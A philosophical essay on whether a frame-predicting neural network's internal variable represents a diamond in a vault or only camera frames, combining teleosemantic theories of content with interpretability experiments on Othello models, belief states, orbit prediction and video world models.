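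This argument does not establish what the variable represents. Sober's toy sorted balls for their size, although colour picked out the same balls, so two descriptions can apply to the same cases while only one gives the function. Tracking the frame and tracking the diamond also do not always coincide. With a single frame to predict, the network that tracks the frame has no prediction error, yet there is no diamond in 100 of the 9,000 episodes in which its variable is high. Pain and Mann can reply that the error would appear over a longer run, as it does when the screen comes down, but then their argument also depends on how varied the later input is.

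They aren't entirely consistent about what a prediction describes, either. When they discuss the rat, they say the descriptive relation holds between the prediction and the lever. But in the caption to their diagram of prediction signals, they say it holds between the prediction and the upcoming sensory input of the level below, which is what a frame theorist would say.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

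Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most direct attempt to attribute functions that concern the world to a predictor. In the abstract of the version of their paper published in 2026, they set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. V can easily meet the first condition. Frame theorists and defenders of the diamond disagree about whether it meets the second.

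To show how a language model could meet that condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function. The model's proximate function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions, which they describe in a 2025 version as "broader, more abstract goals", are what it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Their main examples come from later training on human feedback, but they argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. They cite a network that was trained only on transcripts of Othello games and learned to track the board. In the 2023 draft, they say that in such a case the proximate function "gives rise to" an ultimate one, because learning the rules of the game is the most efficient way to predict the moves.

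It is surprising, then, that Coelho Mollo and Millière are so cautious about networks with much richer input. Their S-model, the network that learns from brain implants, has access to sights, sounds and movements. They introduced it as a counterpart to a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages without seeing what they describe. The S-model's recordings carry far more information than the octopus's messages do, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. Both systems learn to predict the next item in a series that other creatures produced, and richer links among a network's states do not determine what any of those states has the function of tracking.

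If efficient prediction can give the Othello network the function of tracking a board, one might expect it to give the S-model the function of tracking coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière's partial answer is that games have explicit rules and a fixed stock of pieces and positions, so they have a definite standard of correctness, whereas ordinary text is messy and open-ended. The vault seems to fall in between, because it contains few objects but no explicit rules determine what can happen to them.

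Coelho Mollo and Millière are also sceptical about CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image and caption in a batch into a vector, and training makes the vectors of each matching pair more similar and those of every other image-caption combination less similar. In 2023, they concluded that CLIP's states are not about things in the world, because nothing in this procedure gives them a function beyond the matching task. In 2025, they said only that it was doubtful whether prediction-style training could make those states about things in the world.

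A defender of the diamond can't simply accept this verdict, because the explanation-of-success reply seems to apply to CLIP too. An image matched the caption "a dog on a beach" because somebody had photographed a dog on a beach. But if a photograph shows a lifelike cardboard dog and the caption calls it a dog, CLIP succeeds by matching them, and no later photograph of the same scene shows the cardboard from behind. CLIP is therefore like a video predictor with only one frame to predict. Its case gives little reason to deny that a network that must also predict what the camera will record after the screen comes down has a variable about the diamond.

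The term "ultimate function" needs more defence than it gets. When biologists trace a trait's benefits, they usually follow its effects forwards: the frog's strike catches a fly, the fly feeds the frog, and the frog has offspring. A chatbot that learns from human feedback fits this pattern, since it produces tokens, the tokens make up an answer, and people reward the answer if it is true. In the Othello case, however, tracking the board comes before the prediction, as a means of predicting the next token, and the prediction serves no further goal in training. Likewise, tracking the diamond is at most a means of matching frames, so "ultimate" is a misleading word for it.

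A means can still have a function of its own. The function of heart valves is to prevent blood from flowing backwards, even though they have this function only because it helps the heart pump. Similarly, the part of the network that produces V could have the function of making V track the diamond, because this helps the decoder match frames. But this reply already assumes that the diamond explains the decoder's success. If the frame theorist is right that facts about frames are enough to explain it, the producer's function is to make V track those facts. Calling a function "ultimate" therefore doesn't give either side a new reason.

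The argument from efficiency does give a reason to expect the network to track the diamond. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a situation can be described in words in many different ways. A network could memorise the sequences it has seen, or it could represent the underlying causes and work out the sequences from them, and the second strategy saves more as the number of sequences per situation grows. Suppose the planned actions in the vault determine which of the next twenty frames the screen will cover. There are 2²⁰ possible schedules, just over a million. A network with one variable for the diamond can handle them all by applying a single rule twenty times: draw a diamond if the diamond is there or the screen is up. A network with a separate variable for each frame would have to learn where the diamond is twenty times.

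This makes it likely that training would build and keep a variable that tracks the diamond, at least if the network's architecture lets it reuse the rule. The variable would last partly because the same diamond is present in all twenty frames, or missing from all of them, so one variable can serve for every frame. The frame theorist can reply that the variable lasted because it summarized twenty frames well, but she then has to explain what made such a short summary possible.

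In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may "in certain domains" select for states that track the structure behind the data. They add that a model with pixels as input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. The two-frame example and its extension suggest that such a history might include frames from before and after a change that separates the diamond from its image. But light reflected from the pedestal also helped to produce those frames, so someone who says the network represents the diamond still needs a reason to explain its good predictions by the diamond rather than the light.

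## Rules for choosing the distant cause over the near one

Light from the diamond enters the lens, the camera produces frames, and the network computes V from those frames. Animal perception depends on similar causal chains. When a hiker sees a snake, nearly everyone would say that the resulting brain state is about the snake. The distality problem is to explain why that state is about the snake and not its image on the retina.

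Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem for producer-based theories with cells in a toad's midbrain that fire when a worm crawls past. The toad's visual system responds to the worm by responding to its image. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that the system has the function of responding to both, so her theory needs a further rule to determine which of the two the cells represent.

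### Which thing, and which property of it

People who agree that the firing of the toad's cells represents the worm can still disagree about whether it represents the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small, long and moving. Garson separates this disagreement from the distality problem because it concerns which property of the object the toad represents, not which object. Neander settles it by asking what would have happened if an object had some of these properties without the others. A piece of cardboard with the right shape and motion would have made the cells fire, while food without that shape and motion would not. She concludes that the cells represent shape and motion.

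A solution to the distality problem would settle whether V, in the vault example, is about the diamond or its image, but not whether V distinguishes a diamond from a glass copy. A good copy on the pedestal would presumably raise V just as the diamond does, and by Neander's test V would then represent something on the pedestal that looks like a diamond. So if a rule selects "the diamond" over its image, it shows only that V is about the thing on the pedestal. That would make V wrong when somebody alters the camera to show a diamond in an empty room, but not when a thief leaves a good copy.

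Predictors add a complication, because some frames come before V and others after it. Neander's theory is causal, so it excludes the coming frame, but it still has to exclude the image in the frames the camera has already recorded.

### Following information outwards

Some recent theories try to determine content from statistical dependence alone. On Chris Eliasmith's theory, for example, a neural response represents whichever causally related events it statistically depends on most. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that such theories pick out a cause too close to the response. Cells in the brain's face area may fire reliably for faces, but they normally depend even more closely on cells in the thalamus that are active whenever a face is in view. The theory therefore implies that the face area represents activity in the thalamus.

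Eliasmith's remedy is to exclude anything that the brain's own computations connect to the state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still allows candidates outside the brain, such as photons, and wrongly excludes cases in which one brain state represents another. In a predictor, the remedy would exclude the network's earlier layers but not the input frame, which is the nearest thing outside them. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a state might correlate best with something near and still have the function of representing something farther away, but they add that it would then be unclear whether information played any important role in the theory.

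Neander still uses information to choose the content, but function determines the candidates. Suppose a system has the function of responding to both Q and C. If Q carries information about C, but C does not carry information about Q, then the content is C. A worm-shaped retinal image carries information about a worm, but not the reverse, so the toad's cells represent the worm.

Neander's rule needs a notion of information that isn't purely statistical, since causes and effects carry statistical information about each other. The natural alternative is a causal notion, on which effects carry information about their causes. The rule then amounts to choosing the more distant cause.

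It is hard to say where a rule that favors the more distant cause should stop. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to catch only the red ones because toads need potassium. The insect's redness carries information about the potassium inside it, so Neander's rule implies that the toad represents potassium. But Neander holds that perception represents surface properties, and Garson thinks she must either change the rule or accept that perception can represent hidden properties. A similar problem could arise in the vault. If the diamond stays on its pedestal only as long as the lock holds, its presence carries information about the lock. If training also gave V's producer the function of responding to the lock by way of the diamond, V would mean that the lock has held.

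### Several routes to one state

In 1986, Dretske proposed a rule that depends on how many ways an animal can detect something. His magnetic bacteria have only one way of finding oxygen-poor water, and he thought that in such cases there is no principled reason to choose the distant cause. Garson gives an example with two ways of detecting something, a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to produce the same inner state, R. Saying that R is about the snake's appearance would be arbitrary, because R is just as closely connected with the rattle, and the obvious cause of both is the snake.

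R could still represent the disjunction "a snake-shaped image or a rattling sound". Dretske excludes this by adding a capacity to learn. If the rat learns to associate a certain smell with snakes, that smell can also produce R, and the rat may later learn other triggers. The list of sensory triggers is finite at any moment, but only "snake" stays correct as the list changes. On Dretske's full rule, R represents a distant thing if that thing can produce R by several sensory routes and the animal can keep acquiring new ones.

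The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning ends at death, so there is then a complete list of the routes the animal ever acquired. Dretske might reply that the animal could have acquired other routes, but Loewer was unsure whether this would work. The rule also seems to deny content to innate perceptual systems. By 1988, Dretske no longer required learning for all content, only for content that explains behaviour. This leaves unexplained why innate perception is about distant things.

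Garson defends the learning requirement by arguing that the mechanism kangaroo rats share has the function of producing R in response to whatever triggers each rat's learning picks out. The rats have no species-wide mechanism for producing R in response to one particular list of triggers. Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that this approach faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. Changing functions might cause trouble because, if learning can itself confer functions, as Millikan holds, a rat that has learned to react to a smell may have acquired a mechanism for responding to that smell. The list of triggers would then again be a candidate for what R represents.

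### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte's own rule, from 2018, relies on perceptual constancy. White paper still looks white when you carry it from sunlight into a dim room, although much less light reaches your eyes. A constancy mechanism produces the same perceptual state when the stimulation varies but the object's property stays the same. Schulte's example is a toad looking at an object 1 cm tall. The same cells fire when the object is far away (2 degrees high on the retina, which works out at a distance of about 29 cm) and when it is less than 2 cm away (32 degrees high).

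Although the size of the image varies, an object of the right kind is present every time the cells do what selection favoured them for. Schulte calls such a cause a normal cause. According to his rule, a perceptual state produced by a constancy mechanism represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. This excludes contents like "an image 2 degrees high, or 3 degrees high, or 4". When several normal causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate one. The toad in his example therefore represents a red insect and not the potassium, which is a more remote cause of the firing.

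Garson objects that a constancy mechanism is only one way for many inputs to produce one state. Schulte's argument for constancy would work equally well for Dretske's broader class, which includes states that both sight and sound can produce, so Schulte needs a separate reason for the restriction. He could answer that he meant to explain only perception, but Garson prefers the more general theory. Garson also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc, because Schulte adds it to get the right answer, whereas Dretske points to a fact about how some animals learn. Garson thinks immediacy concerns the other problem, since redness and potassium are both properties of the insect. That seems right for the insect, but the lock and the diamond are different objects, so a rule for choosing distant causes does need a stopping point.

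Balthazar's more damaging objection is that constancy mechanisms may work by detecting something that the near causes share. For example, a white surface that reflects all the light and a grey one that reflects half might fill your view. Under light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to your eye. If the light halves, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface still sends twice as much as the grey one, so a simple visual system could achieve constancy by treating the brightest region as white.

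Whenever this system correctly registers white, the white surface is present, but so is a pattern in the incoming light in which one region is brighter than the rest. Schulte's argument therefore fails to exclude this pattern, which is the near cause. If the light falls unevenly, with intensity 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the surfaces reflect 3 and 4.5 units, and the system registers the grey surface as white. Balthazar thinks real constancy mechanisms use more complicated features of the light in a similar way.

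Schulte could answer that a surface's colour is more natural than a relation between patches of light. Balthazar replies that a relation need not be disjunctive, and that the physical basis of colour often involves relations too. An electron can absorb light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant one. The light a surface reflects therefore depends on differences in energy, much as the brightest region depends on differences in brightness.

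For an artificial network, we can make the point exactly. V is some function *g* of the network's input:

V = *g*(input)

Let G be the set of inputs for which *g* is high. Whenever V is high, the near cause, which is the input, belongs to G, no matter how much the images vary. Schulte's rule excludes the property of belonging to G only if it is less natural than the diamond's presence.

### Three imaginary predictors

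The rules give different answers for a predictor with one fixed camera, a predictor with twelve cameras that all feed V, and a predictor that learns to use a newly installed scale under the pedestal.

| Rule | One fixed camera | Twelve cameras | A new scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest statistical dependence | The image | A pattern across the images | A pattern across images and scale readings |
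| Neander's informational asymmetry | The diamond | The diamond | The diamond |
| Dretske's several routes and learning | No answer | No answer | The diamond, if training recruits the right signs |
| Schulte's constancy mechanisms | No answer | The diamond, if it is the most natural cause | No answer |

Neander's rule always selects the diamond over the sensor readings because the diamond causes the readings and never the reverse. This assumes that training gave V's producer the function of responding to the diamond, and that some further condition keeps the rule from selecting the lock, which is a more distant cause.

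Suppose engineers fix the single camera to a wall under a steady lamp, so that the diamond always produces nearly the same patch of pixels. Dretske's rule can't choose between the diamond and this patch, because there is only one route to V. Schulte's rule fails for a reason Balthazar gives. A creature may be capable of constancy but have a history in which the near cause never varied, so that the object and its image were both present every time. Dimming the lamp occasionally would introduce some variation, but V might still follow the contrast between the diamond's pixels and the pedestal's.

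With twelve cameras at different angles, no single image accompanies V every time. Dretske can therefore deny that V is about any one view, but he can't exclude the list of all twelve unless the network can add a thirteenth. Schulte can exclude the list if it is more disjunctive than "the diamond is there", but how disjunctive it is depends on how we describe it. Suppose V is high when at least seven cameras show a diamond. A list of the 1,586 combinations of cameras that meet this condition would be highly disjunctive. But "most of the cameras show a diamond" describes the same combinations and is about as simple as "the diamond is on the pedestal".

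In the remaining case, the engineers install the scale and continue training the network until the scale's reading can raise V even when someone covers the lens. Schulte's rule doesn't apply, because he limits it to perceptual states and, on Garson's understanding, each constancy mechanism works within a single sense. Dretske's rule seems to imply that V represents the diamond, which causes both the image and the weight reading.

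This answer depends on what else training would connect to V. Suppose that the engineers also install a sensor that detects when someone has put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A network that has to predict only the next frame would predict better if this sensor raised V, since the next frame always shows a diamond when the screen is up. The routes to V would then start from the diamond's image, its weight and the presence of a fake picture, which all indicate that the next frame will show a diamond. Dretske doesn't require a state to be an effect of what it indicates, so his theory can't rule out the next frame as what V represents as quickly as Neander's does. If the network also had to predict what the camera records after the screen comes down, it would predict better with the scale connected to V and the screen sensor connected to a separate variable. The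 routes to V would then have the diamond in common.

An objection closely parallel to Loewer's applies here, because the network acquires no more routes once the engineers freeze its weights. The capacity to acquire them also belonged to the training program, whereas a rat's capacity to learn is part of the rat. A network with fixed weights would fit Dretske's rule better if it could work out from its recent input how to use an unfamiliar sensor.

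### What a consumer theorist can borrow

These rules mostly concern what a state's producer responds to, while Millikan looks at what explains its consumer's success, so she can exclude the image on the frog's retina without an extra rule. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga gives a general form of Millikan's test, in which we hold fixed that the sign has occurred and ask what else explains the consumer's success.

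In the predictor, this test excludes the frames that the network has already received because, given that V is high, they do nothing more to make the decoder's picture match the next frame. But the test doesn't exclude the next frame, which is what frame theorists think V is about. Neander's theory excludes the next frame but has trouble excluding the earlier ones.

A consumer theorist could therefore borrow the requirement that V respond to whatever it represents. Together, the two requirements exclude the earlier frames and the coming one. They also exclude the light, because the light that helped raise V is gone by the time the camera records the next frame, and the light that will form that frame arrives too late to affect V. The diamond meets both requirements because it lasts long enough to affect the frames before and after. But a picture that stays on a screen meets them too. If training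 included screens, V might only represent something in front of the lens that looks like a diamond.

Adopting this requirement would also mean giving up part of Millikan's theory, including her account of magnetic bacteria, whose magnets don't respond to oxygen. It would limit V to where the diamond is now, but an owner choosing between plans wants to know where it will be.

A consumer theorist might also adapt Artiga's rule for deciding which property of an object a state represents. When a Normal explanation has to mention several properties that tend to occur together, the content is the one that best explains why the others occur. One measure of this is how many of the others it explains. Suppose the candidates are the diamond's presence, the light from it and two later frames that show it. By this measure, the diamond's presence is the content because it explains the other three, while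 the light explains only the two frames and neither frame explains any other candidate.

This rule gives a reason to prefer the diamond to the light, but it won't persuade a frame theorist. It applies only to properties that the Normal explanation already has to mention, and the frame theorist denies that the diamond is one of them. If the explanation has to mention only the two frames, neither frame explains the other, so both remain in the content.

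### Accepting that nothing decides

Perhaps there is no fact about whether V represents the diamond or the frame. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) argues that teleosemantics can accept results like this. If a state meets a theory's conditions for having several contents, it has all of them, and Bergman calls the set its indeterminacy profile. V's profile might contain "the diamond is there" and "the frame will show a diamond" but nothing about the weather outside. This differs from giving V the single content "the diamond is there and the frame will show it", which would be false whenever either half was.

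Artiga counts it against a theory if it allows several contents where science and common sense find only one. Bergman answers that we need content to judge when a representation is wrong, make sense of the behaviour it causes and identify what it indicates. A frog's visual state is a better indicator of a passing speck than of an insect, but the frog's strike makes more sense if there is an insect. We therefore learn more about the frog by mentioning both contents than by mentioning one. On this view, each content gives one respect in which the present occasion can resemble the past successes that explain why the frog has such states, so a state can be correct in some respects and not in others.

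This is a serious problem for the vault. If somebody steals the diamond and makes the camera still show it, V is correct about the frame and incorrect about the diamond, and there is no further answer to whether V is mistaken. Bergman recognises that people usually think of truth as all or nothing, and suggests that a representation may be correct without being true. But this doesn't answer the owner's question, which was whether a high V in an empty room is an error that better training might remove.

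V's content also wouldn't help the owner predict what V will do in new situations. Bergman discusses a case from Manolo Martínez in which a speck moves too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules for pairing the frog's visual states with conditions in the world match on every past success but differ on this speck. If nobody tampered with the camera during training, the same problem arises for V with the first altered image.

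Near contents are also the ones Bergman finds hardest to accept. The version of teleosemantics he examines allows the frog's state to represent an image on its retina, which most theorists find highly implausible. He leaves open whether to accept this content or move to a stricter theory. He suggests that people might still mention just one content because they choose whichever suits what they are trying to explain. An engineer investigating why the predicted images are blurred might say that V represents the frame, and the vault's owner might say that it represents the diamond. Neither would be wrong, but the owner's choice would not make V go down when a thief takes the diamond and alters the camera.

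## Experiments on what predictors encode and use

The reply for diamonds claims that training on observations alone produces variables that track hidden things, and that the decoder relies on those variables. Nobody has built the vault, but researchers have tested both claims on networks that predict board games, random sequences, orbits and video. The first three kinds of network predict moves, symbols and positions, respectively, instead of camera frames.

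Researchers can test the first claim with probes. To test the second, they edit the activations to correspond to a different hidden state and check whether the output changes to match.

### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. It had no access to the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to match an altered board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the encoded board state plays a causal role in the model's predictions.

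The first probes worked well only if they were non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model's variables track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels a linear probe is enough, and adding a vector to the activations changes which player the model represents as owning a square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them.

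A model that represented only moves would probably compute the set of legal next moves without any square-by-square board. If it represented the board, each square should have its own variable, and editing that variable should change every prediction that depends on the square. The results of such edits favour the board hypothesis. But swapping the colour of every disc and also whose turn it is would leave exactly the same moves legal for the rest of the game, so colour matters only relative to the player. The model encodes just those features of the board that help to predict moves, which a frame theorist can accept as readily as her opponent can.

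Another experiment fits her view better. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They trained models on a small sample of labelled games, then looked at how the models labelled other games. A model that sorts games by their boards should not give two different boards the same label more often than chance. On a measure of how well models kept different boards apart, a transformer scored 0.84 when it started from random weights, but only 0.62 when it had first been trained to predict moves. The models were especially likely to treat two boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When trained to output the whole board, models often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

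This result is compatible with the edits, because they test what the model's own output layers use, while the labelling test measures what further training picks up most easily. Boards that allow the same moves now will usually allow different moves later, so distinguishing them can still help a network predict whole games.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

A complete list of Othello moves fixes the board, whereas the vault's predictor often has to guess whether the diamond is there. Hidden Markov models are a simple setting for studying such guesses. A process moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The best way to predict them is to keep a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief state, and to revise these probabilities after each symbol. Write η for the row of probabilities and T(*x*) for the table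 of chances of emitting symbol *x* while moving from one given state to another. Then

new η = η T(*x*) / (η T(*x*) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Here is what an observer who starts with no idea of the position in the cycle should believe:

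| Digits seen | Chance that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the next two digits are 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The three belief states give the same prediction for the next digit and differ only in their predictions for later digits. A network whose variables represented only the next observation could represent all three states identically, but a network that tracked the hidden state would distinguish them.

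Shai and colleagues ran this test on a process that emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which agree about the next digit. The researchers fitted a linear map from a trained transformer's activations to the belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained the distances between the resulting points well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while differences in the next-digit prediction explained them poorly (0.31). So the network encodes distinctions that predicting the next digit alone doesn't require. Its loss scored only one digit at a time, but the network also had to predict the later digits, as with the vault's second frame.

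These results come from decoding, which can mislead because it sometimes works about as well on untrained networks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and compared them with identical untrained networks. When the symbols were good clues to the hidden state, the average error in recovering beliefs was 0.029 for the trained networks and 0.032 for the untrained ones. With poorer clues, it was about 0.025 for both, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did better than either. But *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found that untrained networks fitted the belief states of their processes badly.

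Even an excellent probe can pick out a direction that the network hardly uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed this by editing the activations of a transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on a three-state process called Mess3. The researchers found directions for the transformer's beliefs in three ways, shifted the activations along those directions, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief.

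| How they chose the directions | Error in decoding beliefs | Error in output after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for the edits that work best | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decodes about 40 times more accurately than the penalised one, but its edits are about 100 times worse. The reason lies in the formula for a probe's weight on each independent direction of variation:

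weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5, and another, which the network ignores, has a covariance of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.00001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.2 and 10, so the ignored direction gets most of the weight. A penalty of 0.01 barely changes the first weight and cuts the second to about 0.01. An owner who chose V because it decoded the diamond most accurately could also end up relying on a direction the network ignores.

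The penalised probe's success shows that the network uses something that corresponds to the belief state. But *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol determine each other. Any edit to one is therefore an edit to the other, so this experiment can't distinguish a variable about the hidden state from a variable about the next observation.

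Balcells and colleagues tried to separate the two in six open language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Without training the models further, they prompted them with sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and for two of the four families of processes the probes did better than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence, but not with an arbitrary one, shifted the models' predictions to match the new belief. The match was often about as accurate as the match between an unedited model's predictions and its own belief.

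Part of a belief state determines the next symbol, and Balcells and colleagues concede that this part alone could have caused the change in output. They therefore also shifted beliefs in directions that leave the next-symbol probabilities unchanged. Later layers carried the shifted information, but it remains unresolved whether that information affects predictions further ahead. Evidence that it does would be the most useful result for the question about V, because a variable about the hidden state should change the second prediction even when the first stays the same.

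Other work has extended the finding to more complicated data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports belief states about a hidden variable that the researchers planted in ordinary-looking prose. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two processes that respond to each other, and found the beliefs about each process in a separate part of the activations. In their main example, they replaced the belief about one process and kept the belief about the other. The edit moved the output about 98 per cent of the way from the unedited output to the correct prediction for the new combination. That is hard to reconcile with a network that stores only a single summary of the next observation, though such edits did not work well for some of the other processes they tried.

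### Predicting orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned about forces. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, which it received as lists of positions. Its predictions of later positions were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its force predictions were poor. In a larger version of this test, they looked for a formula that fitted its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

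A network that represented the physical state behind the orbits should have needed little help to output forces. A network that represented only positions would not have had this advantage, so the result seems to favour the frame theorist. But the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path because it cancels out of the acceleration. A network could therefore track everything that shapes the recorded orbits and still be unable to calculate the force. This can't fully explain the result, because the fitted formulas also got the effect of distance wrong.

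Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates for a single planet and varied how many past positions each could use.

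| Past positions available | R² for decoding the force | R² for decoding the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The activations of a network given two positions encode the quantities needed for Newton's method. When a network is given a hundred positions, its activations encode the ellipse instead, as if it followed Kepler in fitting a curve to past positions and extending it. This network also makes better long-range predictions than the first. A network can therefore predict well without encoding the hidden quantity a researcher has in mind. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't show that either network relies on what they decoded.

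Even a successful edit to the force would not have shown that the variable was about force. For short time steps,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

Suppose a planet's horizontal coordinate goes from 1.000 to 0.980 to 0.921 in time steps of 0.2. At constant velocity it would have reached 0.960, so it fell short by 0.039. Dividing by 0.2² gives about 0.98, the size of its acceleration in that direction. A variable that tracks the force per unit of mass therefore also tracks how far the next position will depart from a straight-line extrapolation of the previous two, and this second description refers only to positions.

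### Objects that go out of sight

Video models are closer to the case of a network that predicts camera frames. The V-JEPA models learn by predicting missing parts of a video, but they predict features computed by another copy of their own encoder rather than pixels. According to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), V-JEPA's prediction errors are reliably larger for videos that break the laws of physics, whereas comparable models that predict pixels perform near chance. This doesn't show that the network keeps a variable for each object, because a surprising video might raise the error for many reasons.

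Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed the encoders of the newer V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. About a third of the way through the V-JEPA 2 encoders, probes rapidly become able to distinguish possible from impossible events, and the direction of motion becomes easy to decode. But the direction of motion is spread over tens of dimensions, and changing it requires editing dozens of them together. An owner looking for a single V might find that no single direction in the activations serves as V.

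In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports that adding one vector, taken from a probe, to VideoMAE's activations controls whether the model judges a scene to be possible. But this "judgment" is the same probe's output, which naturally rises when the probe's own direction is added to the activations. Alam didn't look at predicted frames, so the experiment doesn't show what the decoder uses.

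*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) is the most informative study for the vault. Xie and Alanwar showed V-JEPA 2 a moving ball, then withheld the strip of the picture in which the ball would continue and let the predictor fill it in. They compared its prediction with the encoder's features for the same clip with and without the ball in that strip. For one large version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the features of the clip with the ball in 92 per cent of 60 scenes just after the ball disappeared from the input, and in none of the scenes about a quarter of a second later.

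In another test, a box closed over the ball. For three and a half seconds, a probe on the encoder's features for the closed box could detect whether there was a ball inside, with a score of at least 0.91 out of 1. But when the box opened after half a second, the same kind of probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes. So the encoder carries information about the hidden ball that the predictor barely uses. Those features represent the ball on a theory that equates content with information, but not on Millikan's theory, at least as far as this predictor is concerned, because no consumer's success has depended on their matching the ball.

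A video predictor that represents the room should continue to represent an object when nothing in view indicates that it is there, while one that represents only what the camera shows should lose it. The released V-JEPA 2 mostly lost such objects, and VideoMAE retained almost nothing about them. Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts a video piece by piece from its past, had mixed results. It retained a ball in a stationary box for over two seconds but lost one that a moving box carried away.

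Prediction may still be able to produce such variables, despite these failures. Xie and Alanwar gave V-JEPA 2's predictor another 3,000 training steps on clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Its predictions then contained the ball in every test scene, even after almost three seconds, and contained no ball when the box had always been empty. Predictors trained on similar scenes without the box clips still left the ball out in at least 82 per cent of cases. This difference would be expected if the argument from later frames is right.

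The extra training produced something less flexible than knowledge of where the ball is. When Xie and Alanwar returned to the withheld strip and showed the predictor, at the end of the clip, that the ball had gone, it still filled in a ball for more than a second and a half of the gap in most scenes. They describe the result as a prior, a standing expectation that hidden balls persist. The predictor acquired this expectation from scenes much like the test scenes, though the expectation mostly persisted with natural backgrounds. Since the box always opened, "the ball is in the box" and "the open box will show a ball" were true in the same clips.

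### Use, function and the whole future

A successful edit shows that the decoder uses V, but on Millikan's theory V's function depends on why training kept V and the decoder's response to it. In the language models that Balcells and colleagues tested, editing the models' beliefs worked even for newly designed processes that were unlikely to have been in the training data, so those particular beliefs can't have lowered the loss during training. If they have a function, it must come from a more general mechanism that training favoured for tracking hidden patterns in text, much as a new pattern on a chameleon's skin gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

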